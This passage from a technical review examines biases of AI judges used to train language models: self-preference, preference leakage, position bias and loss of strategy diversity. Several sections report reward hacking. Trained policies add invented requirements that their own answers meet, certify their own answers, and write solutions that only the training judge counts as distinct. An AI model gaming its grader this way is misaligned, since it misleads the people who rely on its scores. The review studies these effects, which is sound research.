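A chooses its own answer 70 times and the panel chooses it 60 times, so only the extra 10 points suggest bias. Counting all 15 illegitimate choices would overstate the bias, because A also departs from the panel five times in B's favour. If B were the judge and chose its own answers 45 times, it would still be favouring itself by 5 points, because the panel chooses them only 40 times.

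*Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measures self-preference this way. When a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model compared its own answers with a Llama model's, it chose its own 52.3 percent of the time. The panel chose Qwen's answers 54.5 percent of the time, so Qwen slightly underrated itself. Among Qwen models compared with the same large Llama model, the measured bias fell from 41.7 points at 0.5 billion parameters to 2.1 points at 14 billion. But a judge that picks at random chooses its own answer half the time, so if the panel almost always prefers the Llama model's answer, random picking alone produces a measured bias of nearly 50 points. The smallest model may therefore be bad at judging rather than biased.

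Researchers don't need a panel when a program can check the answers. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) measured how often a judge passed requirements that an answer had failed, then divided the rate for the judge's own answers by the rate for unrelated models' answers. On LiveCodeBench, a programming test, the ratio was about 20 for GPT-5, 6 for gpt-oss-120b and 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-5's verdicts were 97 percent accurate overall, so the errors behind its ratio were rare. On IFEval's simple writing instructions, most ratios were only slightly above 1.

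A judge can have a high ratio without favoring its own style. A model that misreads a programming problem while solving it will probably misread it again while grading, and so accept its own wrong solution.

### How much do judges favour themselves?

*UDA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found the widest range when it compared the rating each judge gave itself on Arena-Hard with the average rating the other judges gave it. GPT-4o rated itself 38 percent lower than the others did, and GLM-4-Flash rated itself 90 percent higher. On the paper's own set of questions, the range was narrower, from −21 to +56 percent. These are percentages of a chess-style Elo rating, which has an arbitrary zero point, so they don't translate into differences in win rates. The average of the other judges is also an imperfect reference, because it includes any bias most of them share.

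In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) used only pairs of answers that two outside judges had scored within 0.25 points of each other on a ten-point scale. They measured how often each of 20 models chose its own answer in both presentation orders, and subtracted how often it chose a given answer when both came from other models. LongCat-Flash-Chat favoured its own answers most, choosing them 74.1 percent of the time against a baseline of 43.4 percent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 favoured its own least, at 19.3 percent against 42.2 percent. Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three showed no clear bias.

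The baseline counts each pair of other models' answers in both directions, so it measures only how often the judge's verdict is stable. LongCat would therefore seem to favour itself if its answers had some feature that all judges like.

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by holding the answers fixed and changing the judge. The models came from four families, and no judge scored its own answers, only those of another model from its family. Support is the share of comparisons an answer won, with ties counting as half a win.

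| Family that wrote the answers | Support from the judge of the same family | Average support from the other three judges | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% | +8.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% | +7.6 |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% | +7.6 |
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% | +3.4 |

All four judges favoured their own family. If Awuni and colleagues had instead compared the Qwen judge's support for Qwen with its support for other families, its bias would have looked twice as large, because Qwen's answers were the strongest. The same method would have made the Yi judge look unbiased. In a similar comparison in *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), however, the Qwen judge marked its own family down by 2.8 points, while the Gemma and Llama judges favoured theirs by 3.8 and 2.6.

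*RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that reward models also tend to rank answers from the model they were built on higher than other reward models do. Fein and colleagues found that reward models score a text higher or lower depending on how closely it resembles particular models' writing. Their method of editing internal activations removed most of the penalty on hedging but worked poorly on this bias.

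### Why would a grader favour its own kind of text?

A judge might favour its own writing because it recognizes it. In 2024, Arjun Panickssery and colleagues found that models that were better at recognizing their own answers also favoured them more. But recognition can't explain every case. In *Preference Leakage* (2025), Li, Sun and colleagues asked three judges to identify answers by student models trained on the judges' own text. The judges did about as well as random guessing, though two of the three pairs of judges showed a clear preference for their own students. A small classifier trained to tell which of three students had written an answer was right 82 percent of the time. The students' writing therefore had distinctive features, which a judge might respond to without being able to identify the source.

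A second explanation, familiarity, has more support. Awuni and colleagues found that, on average, a judge gave each token in its own family's answers about twice the probability it gave tokens in other families' answers. Accounting for this difference reduced the estimated family preference by 61 percent. That doesn't prove familiarity causes the preference, because some other property could make a text both more predictable to a judge and more appealing.

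Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, followed two model families through successive stages of training. Stories from later stages were more predictable to each family's trained model. But when judging which of two stories was better, the trained models showed little or no increase in their preference for predictable writing. For a typical pair, the data are consistent with an increase of at most 2.7 percentage points in the probability of choosing the more predictable story. If a judge already prefers predictable text, its self-preference could still grow without any change in that preference, because its own writing has become more predictable to it. Only one of the two families leaned towards predictable text.

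Response style is a third possible explanation. When Chen, Wang and colleagues had another model rewrite all the answers in one "attractive" style, the self-preference of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points. Li and colleagues roughly halved the bias between GPT and Gemini judges by removing stylistic features from the students' answers. Removing features of wording reduced it less. Awuni and colleagues found no relationship between overall stylistic similarity and the judges' choices, but their measure could miss details such as lists or hedging. Rewriting also makes an answer less familiar to the model that wrote it, so these experiments can't fully separate the effects of style and familiarity.

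Training history affects both a model's answers and its judgments. Chen, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama and a Qwen model on the same conversations, and self-preference fell from 10.5 to 2.1 points in Llama and from 2.1 to 1.1 in Qwen. The shared training probably made their answers and their judgments more alike. But later training doesn't erase what a model learned first. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) describes two reward models that one developer trained on the same preference data. When the models scored one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, the one built on Gemma scored variants of "Love" highest, while the one built on Llama scored variants of "Freedom" highest. The researchers traced this difference to the probabilities that the original language models assigned to such words.

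### Copying the grader's text or following its scores

A policy can come to resemble its grader in two ways. It can train on text the grader wrote and learn to imitate it, or it can write its own answers and have the grader's scores reinforce those that resemble the grader's writing. The second way works only if some of the policy's answers are already closer to the grader's style than others.

Li and colleagues studied what they call preference leakage, in which a judge favours a student model because the student learned from text by that judge or a related model. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each answered the same 30,000 prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of a student model on each set of answers. The same three models then judged the students against one another.

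The leakage score is the percentage by which a judge's win rate for its own student exceeds the average of the win rates that it and a rival judge give that student. If the judge gave its student 62 percent of the wins and the rival gave it 38 percent, the average would be 50 percent and the score would be 24 percent. The table shows average scores for GPT-4o and Gemini, or related judges, with Mistral students.

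| What the student learned from | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| The judge's own answers | 23.6% |
| Answers by a model trained on the judge's answers | 19.3–22.3% |
| Answers by a close relative of the judge | 8.9% |
| The judge's choices between two sampled answers | 5.2% |
| Answers by a more distant relative of the judge | 2.8% |
| Four of the judge's answers in the prompt, without training | −2.7% |

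The fourth row shows the setup closest to learning from scores alone. The researchers first trained these students on text written by people, then used direct preference optimization on pairs in which the judge had picked the better answer. The judge supplied labels rather than text, and the leakage score was 5.2 percent, less than a quarter of the score under imitation. That is small enough that ordinary differences between training runs might explain some of it.

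Leakage also depends on the judges. GPT-4o and Llama showed almost no leakage when compared with each other (−0.1 percent with Mistral students and 1.7 percent with Qwen students), so all the large scores involve Gemini. Mathematics questions produced less leakage than any other type of question, which suggests the effect may be weaker for reasoning with a definite answer.

The leakage score measures the judge's preferences, not the student's writing style. A student trained on a judge's choices may learn to write the detailed answers the judge favors, even if the judge doesn't write that way. If the judge marks down its own style, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did in the test by Yang and colleagues, training could even make the student write less like the judge.

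### What scores alone could do

The formula for the best policy under a drift penalty shows how a taste for familiar text would change the policy. Suppose a grader's score is q(y) + λ log p(y), where q(y) is the quality of answer y, p(y) is the probability that the grader itself would write it, and λ is the strength of its taste for familiar text. The best policy is then

π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(q(y)/β) × p(y)^(λ/β) / Z.

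The term p(y)^(λ/β) pulls the policy towards the grader's own distribution of answers. For example, suppose a statement has two equally good proofs, one by induction and one by smallest counterexample. The reference policy writes each half the time, while the grader would write the induction proof 80 percent of the time. If λ is half of β, the odds of induction rise from 1 to 2, the square root of the grader's odds of 4, and its share rises to 67 percent. If λ equals β, its share rises to 80 percent, the same as the grader's. If the grader scores familiar text lower and λ is minus half of β, its share falls to 33 percent.

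Real graders don't follow such a simple rule, and evidence from trained policies is scarce. When Liu, Harrington and colleagues trained policies with judges from different model families, the length of the policies' answers changed, but the researchers didn't test whether the answers became more like each judge's own. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) trained several policies under reward models built on different families and found that the best reward model depended on the starting policy. It compared the rewards the policies earned but didn't examine their writing style.

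A grader's scores can change a model's style when the grader measures style directly. *Capturing Classic Authorial Style in Long-Form Story Generation with GRPO Fine-Tuning* (2025) used a judge of stylistic similarity as the main source of reward, and the resulting 8-billion-parameter model matched the style of four chosen authors more closely than open models without this training. The model had also gone through supervised fine-tuning, so its style didn't come from the scores alone. An ordinary grader's preference for its own style would also be much weaker than a reward designed to teach a style.

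Direct tests are rare partly because they take a lot of compute. *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026) describes training a separate policy under each judge as the strongest test of its judges, but instead has them choose among eight finished answers because the full test would take several complete training runs. Researchers could test for stylistic convergence by training one copy of a policy under a Qwen judge and another under a Gemma judge, with the same prompts and rubrics. If the judges pull the copies towards their own styles, Qwen should assign a higher probability to the first copy's answers than to the second's, and Gemma should do the reverse.

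### Models that grade themselves

A model that grades its own answers during training may strengthen habits it already has, since there is no outside style to move towards. In the method analysed in *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026), the reward for an answer is the log-probability that the current model gives it, and each round starts from the model the previous round produced. Under the ideal formula, each round raises every answer's probability to the power 1 + 1/β and then rescales the probabilities to add up to one.

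Suppose the model starts 60 percent of its proofs with induction and 40 percent with a smallest counterexample. With β at 2, induction rises to 65 percent after one round and about 96 percent after five. This calculation does not depend on which approach gives better proofs, so the method helps only if the answers the model is already likely to give also tend to be good. A model that grades itself by writing a verdict would amplify its habits less directly, to the extent that its verdicts favour familiar text.

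*Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, states that training on a model's own rewards amplifies self-preference. For this it cites a study by Wenda Xu and colleagues of self-refinement, in which a model revises its answers using its own feedback. The study shows how a bias can build up over repeated revisions, but revising an answer doesn't change the model's weights. The Gemma model that trained with itself as the judge is a closer example of training on a model's own rewards, but its pass rates don't show whether its reasoning became more like its original style.

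## Does the order in which answers are shown affect what the model learns?

A judge that compares two answers may favour the one in a particular slot regardless of content, which is called position bias. The training program decides where each answer appears, so the policy can't learn to put its answer in the favoured slot the way it can learn to write longer or more confident answers.

### How often does the order decide the verdict?

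In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four judges compare summaries of 200 newspaper articles about science. Each judge saw every pair in both orders and had to pick a winner. The judge least affected by order, gpt-oss-120b, chose the same position both times on as few as 24 percent of pairs, while DeepSeek-V3.1 did so on up to 53 percent.

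A judge choosing at random would also pick the same slot twice on half of the pairs, so those rates alone don't prove a bias. The evidence is that one slot received far more of these repeated choices than the other. When the article came after the summaries, DeepSeek's repeated choices went to the second slot 3.6 times as often as to the first. When the article came before them, they went to the first slot 52 times as often as to the second. In seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge favoured the slot next to the article, so the direction of the bias depended largely on where the prompt placed the article.

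Soumik found almost no position bias in five judges, at most 0.04 on a scale from −1 to 1. But that test allowed ties and used pairs of identical answers, which are easy to call a tie. The summaries were different texts of similar quality, so they were more like the rollouts a judge compares.

### What a random order leaves of the signal

Suppose the verdict depends on the quality gap d between the policy's answer and its rival, and on a pull b towards the first slot. The policy's answer wins with probability σ(d + b) if it comes first and σ(d − b) if it comes second. Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If the program picks the order at random, the chance of winning is

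½[σ(d + b) + σ(d − b)].

When d is zero, this is exactly one half for any b, so two equally good answers have the same expected reward whatever their style. The bias does its damage through the slope, which measures how much a small improvement raises the chance of winning. Near d = 0, the slope is

σ′(b) = σ(b) × [1 − σ(b)].

Without position bias, the slope is 0.25. With b = 2, the first of two equal answers wins 88 percent of the time and the slope falls to 0.105, or 42 percent of the unbiased signal. Larger gaps lose less:

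| Quality gap d | Chance of winning without position bias | Chance of winning with b = 2 and random order | Share of the lead over 50% that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | About 50% | About 50% | 42% |
| 1 | 73% | 61% | 48% |
| 2 | 88% | 74% | 63% |
| 4 | 98% | 94% | 91% |

In *BayesJudge*, Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026) fitted a model of this form, with an added option for ties, to three judges of summaries. In the notation used here, the estimated pull towards the second slot had a size of about 0.2 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 1.1 for GPT-4o mini and 4.7 for Claude Haiku 4.5, though DeepSeek's estimate is compatible with no bias. Ignoring ties, these judges would pass on about 99, 73 and 4 percent, respectively, of the signal between nearly equal answers.

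Near d = 0, the loss shrinks everything that affects the comparison by the same factor. If d is partly quality and partly a bonus for length, the ratio between them stays the same. So when the order is shuffled, position bias acts like random grading error, which slows learning without favouring a style.

Essay marking offers some evidence that order effects can average out over many comparisons. In *LCES* (2025), which builds essay scores from many pairwise comparisons, a small Mistral judge changed its verdict on 51.4 percent of pairs when the order was reversed. Yet correcting for order raised agreement with the human marks only from 0.510 to 0.536, where 1 is perfect, apparently because most of the order effect had already averaged out.

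The effect of order may not average out within a single GRPO group. Suppose the program compares each pair of eight equally good rollouts once and always shows the lower-numbered rollout first. With b = 2, rollout 1 would win 88 percent of its comparisons on average, and rollout 8 only 12 percent. Rollout 1 would typically receive an advantage of about +1.4, close to that of the best proofs in the first example, only because of its number. A different text has that number on the next prompt, so no style is favored in the long run, but much of each update is noise.

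### When the order does favour a style

This protection disappears if the order is tied to some feature of the answers. Suppose a developer collects preference data from two models and always shows the judge the same model's answer first. With b = 2 and equal quality, that model wins 88 percent of the comparisons. A reward model trained on these verdicts would learn to favour whatever distinguishes that model's writing. This would turn the judge's position bias into a style bias that a policy can exploit.

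Even a partial link between order and style can make position bias look like a style bias. In Soumik's padding test, the longer answer came first in 34 of the 50 pairs. A judge with b = 2 and no length bias would choose the longer answer 64 percent of the time, which would look like a length bias of +0.27. The position bias that Soumik measured with identical answers is far too small to produce this effect, but it could be larger when the answers differ. Soumik's original formatting pairs always put the markdown version first, and Soumik later added mirrored pairs to separate the effects of position and formatting.

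Some standard test sets have the same weakness. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested a 7-billion-parameter judge called RRM on pairs of answers to precise instructions. It was right on 29.6 percent of the pairs in one order and 75.8 percent when every pair was reversed. If the better answers had been evenly spread over the two slots, reversing every pair would have made little difference. For example, in *J1*, by Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025), an 8-billion-parameter Llama judge changed its verdict on 44 percent of randomly ordered pairs when they were reversed, but its accuracy barely changed, at 54.7 percent in one order and 54.1 percent in the other.

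*Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) warns that if an image judge is accurate only when the answers are shown in the standard order, its reward partly reflects that order. None of these studies trained a policy on labels linked to the order in this way, so the effect on a policy's style is still a prediction.

By weakening the quality signal, position bias could also give other biases a larger share of the reward, but only if they enter the reward outside the judge's comparison. Suppose the program adds 0.05 to an answer's win rate for using a certain format. Without position bias, a small quality gap of 0.2 adds the same 0.05. With b = 2, the gap must be about 0.48 to match the bonus, so the format counts for more than twice as much relative to quality. If the judge itself preferred the format, position bias would weaken that preference along with the quality signal. Testing this effect would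 require training policies with the same bonus under judges that differ only in position bias, which none of the studies here did.

A policy can also influence how the judge reads the other answer. Liu, Yu and colleagues trained a Llama policy with a judge that compared its rollouts in pairs. The policy learned to add invented requirements that its own answer met. In a later test with GPT-4.1 as the judge, GPT-4.1 tended to treat these requirements as the user's, which counted against the rival answer. The researchers didn't test whether this works better when the policy's answer is shown first.

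### Swapping the order, and what it costs

The usual remedy is to judge each pair in both orders. Xu and colleagues do this by comparing every rollout with one reference answer, which the policy writes by always choosing its most likely next token. The reward is 1 if the rollout wins in both orders, 0.5 if it wins in one and 0 if it wins in neither. For eight rollouts, this takes 16 judge calls, compared with 8 for scoring each rollout on its own and 56 for comparing every pair of rollouts in both orders. Liu, Yu and colleagues rewarded each rollout for its win rate against the rest of its group, and found that training took about six times as long as with single scores.

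Averaging the two verdicts removes the noise caused by random answer order, but it doesn't restore the lost slope, because the expected reward is the same as with a random order. For two equal answers and b = 2, the standard deviation of the reward falls from 0.50 to 0.23. This more than doubles the signal-to-noise ratio, bringing it nearly to that of a single verdict from an unbiased judge.

If the judge reports probabilities instead of bare verdicts, the program can do better by averaging the log odds from both orders. The log odds are d + b in one order and d − b in the other, where d is the judge's preference between the answers and b is its position bias, so the average is exactly d. Zhang, Meng and colleagues prove this for their model. Both orders are necessary because d and b can't be separated using only one.

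For direct preference optimization, Xu and colleagues keep only the pairs on which the two verdicts agree. Under the simple model, with independent verdicts, this also removes the position bias completely. The odds that the answer wins twice rather than loses twice are e^(d + b) × e^(d − b) = e^(2d), so b cancels out. But the filter discards data. With b = 2, it keeps only 21 percent of equally matched pairs, compared with 88 percent of pairs with a gap of 4. It therefore favours pairs in which the judge finds a large difference, even if that difference is mostly length.

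Another approach is to train the judge to be consistent. Whitehouse and colleagues rewarded an 8-billion-parameter judge only when it chose the better answer in both orders. It reversed its choice on 28.7 percent of pairs, compared with 36.8 percent for a judge trained on both orders without this condition. It also judged more pairs correctly in both orders (43.9 percent, compared with 39.1 percent), though the two judges were about equally accurate in a single order. A third judge, trained on the same data to score one answer at a time, ranked 53.8 percent of the pairs correctly and gave equal scores on 9.4 percent. Scoring answers separately was therefore more reliable on this test, and it also took less computation.

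In *FairJudge*, Yang, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained a judge on pairs of answers with changes to order, length and formatting, then rewarded it when its scores for individual answers agreed with its comparisons. Its agreement with human labels on one test rose from 69.6 to 76.8 percent. It reached 75.7 percent without the stage that targeted these biases, so most of the improvement came from the rest of the training.

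Changing the judge's instructions can help too. When Zarei and colleagues let judges declare a tie and had them assess each criterion before deciding, disagreement between the two orders fell by 44 to 65 percent, even when a tie in only one order counted as disagreement. Writing out its reasoning made the small Qwen judge tested by Jayarao and colleagues more consistent. This took about 1.8 times the compute, slightly less than judging each pair twice.

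These studies mostly measured the judges. Xu and colleagues did train policies, but they didn't compare training with and without the swap, so their results don't show how much it helped. A judge that ignores order also doesn't protect against other habits. Their judge, Rubric-ARM, varied by an average of only 1.3 points across different orders, compared with 22 for RRM, but Liu and Wang's policy still learned to certify its own answers under it.

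### The beginning and end of a single answer

Order can matter even when a judge scores one answer at a time. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) varied the order of items in the grading prompt while judges scored single answers against rubrics. Even for gpt-oss-120b, the least biased judge, this changed which answer ranked first on 21 to 38 percent of prompts. If a training program never changes the order, the same criteria could get extra weight for every rollout, and the policy could learn to favour them. Shuffling the order would turn much of that bias into noise.

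The policy controls the order of material within its own answer. If a grader gave the last paragraph more weight than the middle, a policy could put its best work there and leave gaps elsewhere. Evidence for such a preference is indirect and inconsistent. In *Semantic Needles in Document Haystacks* (2026), judges rated the similarity of two documents that differed in one sentence. Moving that sentence changed the rating by up to 16.5 points, but some models penalized early differences more and others penalized late ones more. *On Psychology of AI* (2025) had models rate job candidates from lists of adjectives. Gemini gave higher ratings when the positive adjectives came last, but the other results were inconsistent.

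Order effects are harder to test in long proofs because the steps depend on one another. *Can LLMs Prove Robotic Path Planning Optimality?* (2026) found that AI-written proofs scored higher when their first error came later. Across four settings, the average score rose from 3.65 to 5.29 as the average position of the first error moved from 24 to 31 percent of the way through. A fair grader would also produce this pattern, since an early error can invalidate everything that follows, so the result doesn't show that the grader gives too much weight to openings.

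The end of a mathematical solution may influence graders especially strongly because it contains the final answer. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) cites earlier evidence that judges tend to confirm this answer instead of checking the steps. One of its tests deletes the last quarter of the reasoning and then restores the correct answer. A judge that still accepts the solution has missed the gap in the argument. Researchers could test whether position itself matters by reordering independent parts of a proof, such as a sound lemma and a flawed one, and seeing whether the score changes. If it does, they could train a policy with that grader and check whether the policy's weak steps move to where they lower the score least.

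## Do models trained by AI graders come to reason alike?

A grader applies the same preferences to every rollout, so training on its scores might leave a model with fewer ways of solving a problem. Researchers call this loss of variety homogenization, but they use the word for three claims: that one model's solutions to a problem become more alike, that different models come to resemble one another, and that wording becomes uniform while strategies stay varied. In mathematics, nearly the opposite of the third claim holds, because a policy can keep varying its phrasing while it uses fewer strategies.

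### Counting strategies instead of phrasings

In *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) study approach-level diversity, the variation in strategy among correct solutions to the same problem. Two solutions take different approaches if they differ meaningfully in mathematical tools (such as algebra or geometry), problem setup, or viewpoint (such as coordinates or classical geometry). Differences in notation or layout don't count.

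Common measures of diversity compare wording or embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. Both can mislead. Correct solutions share a lot of text, such as the restated conditions, even when their approaches differ. When the researchers lightly reworded solutions that shared an approach, these measures rated them as less similar than solutions with different approaches.

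Lee and colleagues therefore had GPT-5.2 sort correct solutions into groups by approach. To test this judge, they had 17 people with engineering-related degrees label 80 pairs of solutions as using the same approach or different ones, with two people per pair. The two people agreed on 80 percent of the pairs, and the researchers settled the rest. The judge matched the final labels on 85 percent of the pairs. It was reliable in clear cases but not in borderline ones. Its labels differed from the final ones on only 2 of the 64 pairs on which both people had agreed, but on 10 of the 16 on which they had not.

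The measure of diversity is coverage, the expected number of distinct approaches in 16 correct solutions. If a policy has written M correct solutions to a problem, and nᵢ of them use approach i, then

coverage = Σᵢ [1 − C(M − nᵢ, 16) / C(M, 16)].

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, so the fraction is the chance that a draw of 16 solutions misses approach i. Suppose 62 of 64 correct solutions use one approach and the other two use a second. The common approach is certain to appear and the rare one has a 44 percent chance, so coverage is 1 + 0.44 = 1.44. Lee and colleagues averaged coverage over up to 150 problems, each with at least three workable approaches.

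### Strategies narrow even under verifiable rewards

The main experiment trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems for 100 steps. Every version received a reward for correct final answers, and some also received a bonus for variety. The accuracy figures come from OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad-level problems.

| Training | Accuracy, one attempt | Solved within 32 attempts | Coverage, held-out judge (GPT-5.2) | Coverage, training judge (Qwen) |
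|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.2% | 60.3% | 2.302 | 2.031 |
| GRPO, correctness only | 27.8% | 64.4% | 1.786 | 1.702 |
| Bonus for varied wording | 28.2% | 65.9% | 1.519 | – |
| Judge's bonus, 1/√n | 29.7% | 65.0% | 1.426 | 1.657 |
| Judge's bonus, smoothed | 29.4% | 64.3% | 1.499 | 1.786 |
| Judge's bonus, 1/n | 29.5% | 66.2% | 1.492 | 1.708 |

With no AI grader scoring the reasoning, coverage fell from 2.302 to 1.786. It averaged 1.707 over three runs with different random seeds, and a longer run of 200 steps ended at 1.450. Coverage also fell in a 7-billion-parameter model, from 1.956 to 1.761. The smaller model showed a similar decline with Claude Sonnet 5 as a second judge. If a policy uses fewer strategies after training under an AI grader, the decline may therefore be unrelated to the grader.

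The bonus for varied wording kept the wording varied, but coverage still fell. About 81 percent of the gain in textual variety between steps 25 and 100 came from differently worded solutions that shared an approach.

Chen, Liang and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Breaking Winner-Takes-All* that rollouts compete for individual credit, so a diversity bonus mostly produces superficial variants of solutions that already work. Their method keeps each group's total reward fixed and gives a larger share to correct rollouts that add something the others lack. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model trained this way averaged 46.9 percent on five mathematics tests, 8 points more than with DAPO. But the method measures what a rollout adds using embeddings, so the gain in accuracy doesn't show whether the model used more strategies.

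### Why rewarding correctness can reduce variety

Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar (2026), in *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off*, offer a theory of this narrowing. They treat training as competition among complete solutions. Without a drift penalty or a bonus for randomness, the odds of solution a relative to solution b change according to

d/dt log(pₐ / p_b) = score(a) − score(b),

where pₐ and p_b are the probabilities that the policy writes each solution. GRPO with a correctness reward gives two correct solutions the same score, so the right-hand side is zero and their odds stay the same on average.

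However, if chance upsets the balance, nothing restores it. One batch may happen to contain more correct solutions by induction, and the next batch comes from a policy that favours induction a little more. These random changes accumulate until only a few solutions remain. The equation for this process resembles one that population geneticists use to describe how gene variants disappear by chance.

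Other training methods behave differently. STaR trains a model on its own correct solutions, so the most common one becomes more common and eventually dominates. Direct preference optimization tends to even out the probabilities of preferred solutions, but those solutions may all express the same idea. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar's theorem covers only these three methods, not every reward that consists of a single number.

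The theory makes the measured loss of coverage harder to explain. If a policy divides its attempts equally between a method that succeeds 80 percent of the time and one that succeeds 20 percent of the time, its correct solutions are split 80 to 20. An ideal correctness reward would shift its attempts towards the better method until they were also split 80 to 20, but the mix among correct solutions would not change. Coverage counts only correct solutions, so it shouldn't fall.

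Chance could still reduce it, but probably not separately on each problem, since 100 steps of 128 problems each go through the 7,500 training problems less than twice. Habits that apply to many problems, such as trying algebra first, have far more opportunity to build up. The theory treats each prompt separately, so it leaves out habits shared across problems, which may explain much of the decline.

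### When a judge rewards variety

Lee and colleagues next tried to reward diversity of approach directly. A 35-billion-parameter Qwen judge grouped each problem's correct rollouts by approach, and each rollout in a group of n received a bonus of 1/√n, a smoothed version of 1/√n, or 1/n, depending on the rule. Under the first rule, eight correct rollouts in one group earn about 0.35 each, while two groups of four earn 0.5 each. The policy can earn the larger bonus by using two strategies, or by presenting one strategy in ways that the judge classifies as two.

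According to the held-out judge, coverage ended between 1.426 and 1.499, lower than under GRPO without a diversity reward. With the 1/√n bonus, coverage fell 18 percent from the starting model according to the training judge, but 38 percent according to the held-out judge. Under plain GRPO, it fell 16 and 22 percent, respectively. The two judges therefore disagreed mainly when one of them supplied the reward. The judges in the study by Liu, Yu and colleagues disagreed in a similar way when policies trained on ordinary quality scores. Lee and colleagues conclude that the policy learned to write solutions that only the training judge counted as different.

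The evidence that the judge failed to help is stronger than the evidence that it made matters worse. Each judge-rewarded result comes from a single run of one small model in one domain. These runs also used the same training framework as the bonus for varied wording, which by itself lowered coverage to 1.519, or 1.613 on average over three seeds. The additional loss beyond that baseline is small enough that chance could explain part of it.

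The choice of held-out judge also affects measured coverage. For the policy trained to vary its wording, coverage was 1.519 with GPT-5.2 as the judge and 1.756 with Claude. The published comparison with Claude doesn't include the policies trained on the Qwen judge's bonus.

### What an ordinary grader might add

Unlike most AI graders, which reward quality, the Qwen judge rewarded variety. These studies did not measure how graders that reward quality affect approach-level diversity, but the theory suggests how their effect could differ from that of a verifiable reward.

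In GRPO, a verifiable reward produces no update when all eight rollouts for a problem are correct. But if an AI grader gives four algebraic proofs 0.91 and four equally good geometric proofs 0.90, dividing by the standard deviation gives the algebraic proofs an advantage of +1 and the geometric ones −1. The grader may be under-marking unusual proofs or favoring its own style. If the preference is consistent, it pushes the model toward algebraic proofs on every such problem.

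Random drift would make separate training runs lose different strategies, but a shared AI grader would make them lose the same ones. An AI grader could therefore make models more alike even if each model kept at least as many strategies as it would with a verifiable reward. Researchers could test this by training several models with each kind of reward and comparing which strategies each one keeps.

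*Does LLM Alignment Really Need Diversity?* (2026) trained policies on moral reasoning, using a small Qwen judge with rubrics to provide the reward, and looked at how varied the answers were. The researchers expected moral questions to need methods that preserve a range of answers, but methods that simply maximize the reward did as well or better. In most cases, high-scoring answers were also less varied than in mathematics. But the judge determines which answers score highly, so a judge that favors a narrow range of answers could produce the same result.

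### Do different models converge?

The best-known evidence is *Artificial Hivemind*, in which Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 100 open-ended requests to more than 70 models. They examined 25 in detail, sampling 50 responses to each request and comparing the responses' embeddings. Within a model, the average similarity exceeded 0.8 in 79 percent of cases. Between models, it ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models produced the same motto for a self-help page, word for word.

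These numbers are hard to interpret without knowing how similar responses with different ideas would be. Jiang and colleagues used responses to unrelated requests as a baseline, and these have very low similarity. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, instead compared responses that answered the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Their median similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, so the lower end of the range between models is about what different ideas would produce.

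Some repetition remains. Pairs of responses from the same model scored above 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 80.5 percent of the responses mentioned a river. People might mention rivers about as often, since the metaphor is ancient, but neither study has a usable human comparison.

Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, found that models "say similar things in different words". They compared 18 models on 25 measures, using a scale on which 0 means that two models' responses to a request differ as much as random pairs of responses and 1 means that they are as alike as two responses from the same model. Similarity between models was 0.905 in content, as measured by embeddings, but only 0.341 in phrase overlap and 0.115 in how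 responses open.

The study also followed five model families from 2024 to 2026. Responses from the same model became more alike on 17 of the 22 measures that changed significantly, while responses from different models became less alike on 14 of 21 measures. Embeddings of whole responses instead showed different models becoming more alike, which helps explain why studies that rely on embeddings report growing convergence.

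Much of the similarity appears before any grader has an effect. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, tested two families of open models after each stage of training. Responses to the same request were already very similar after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers. Training on ranked answers and then on verifiable rewards made them only modestly more similar.

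Fortier and colleagues tested whether the example answers had caused the preferences for certain comparisons by training a base Llama model to write metaphors from 30 examples that avoided the test topics. The model still had favourite comparisons for most topics. They then trained another copy with an example that called time a sandwich, but it still compared time to a river in 48 percent of its metaphors about time. The sandwich comparison became common only after they repeated the example five to seven times. The preferences seem to come mostly from pretraining, and later training amplifies them.

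These experiments suggest that AI graders play at most a small part in making models' everyday answers converge. They don't show whether AI graders make models reason alike, because the final stage used verifiable rewards, so no AI grader scored fresh rollouts, and because embeddings are a poor guide to which strategies a model uses.

### Uniform judges and divided readers

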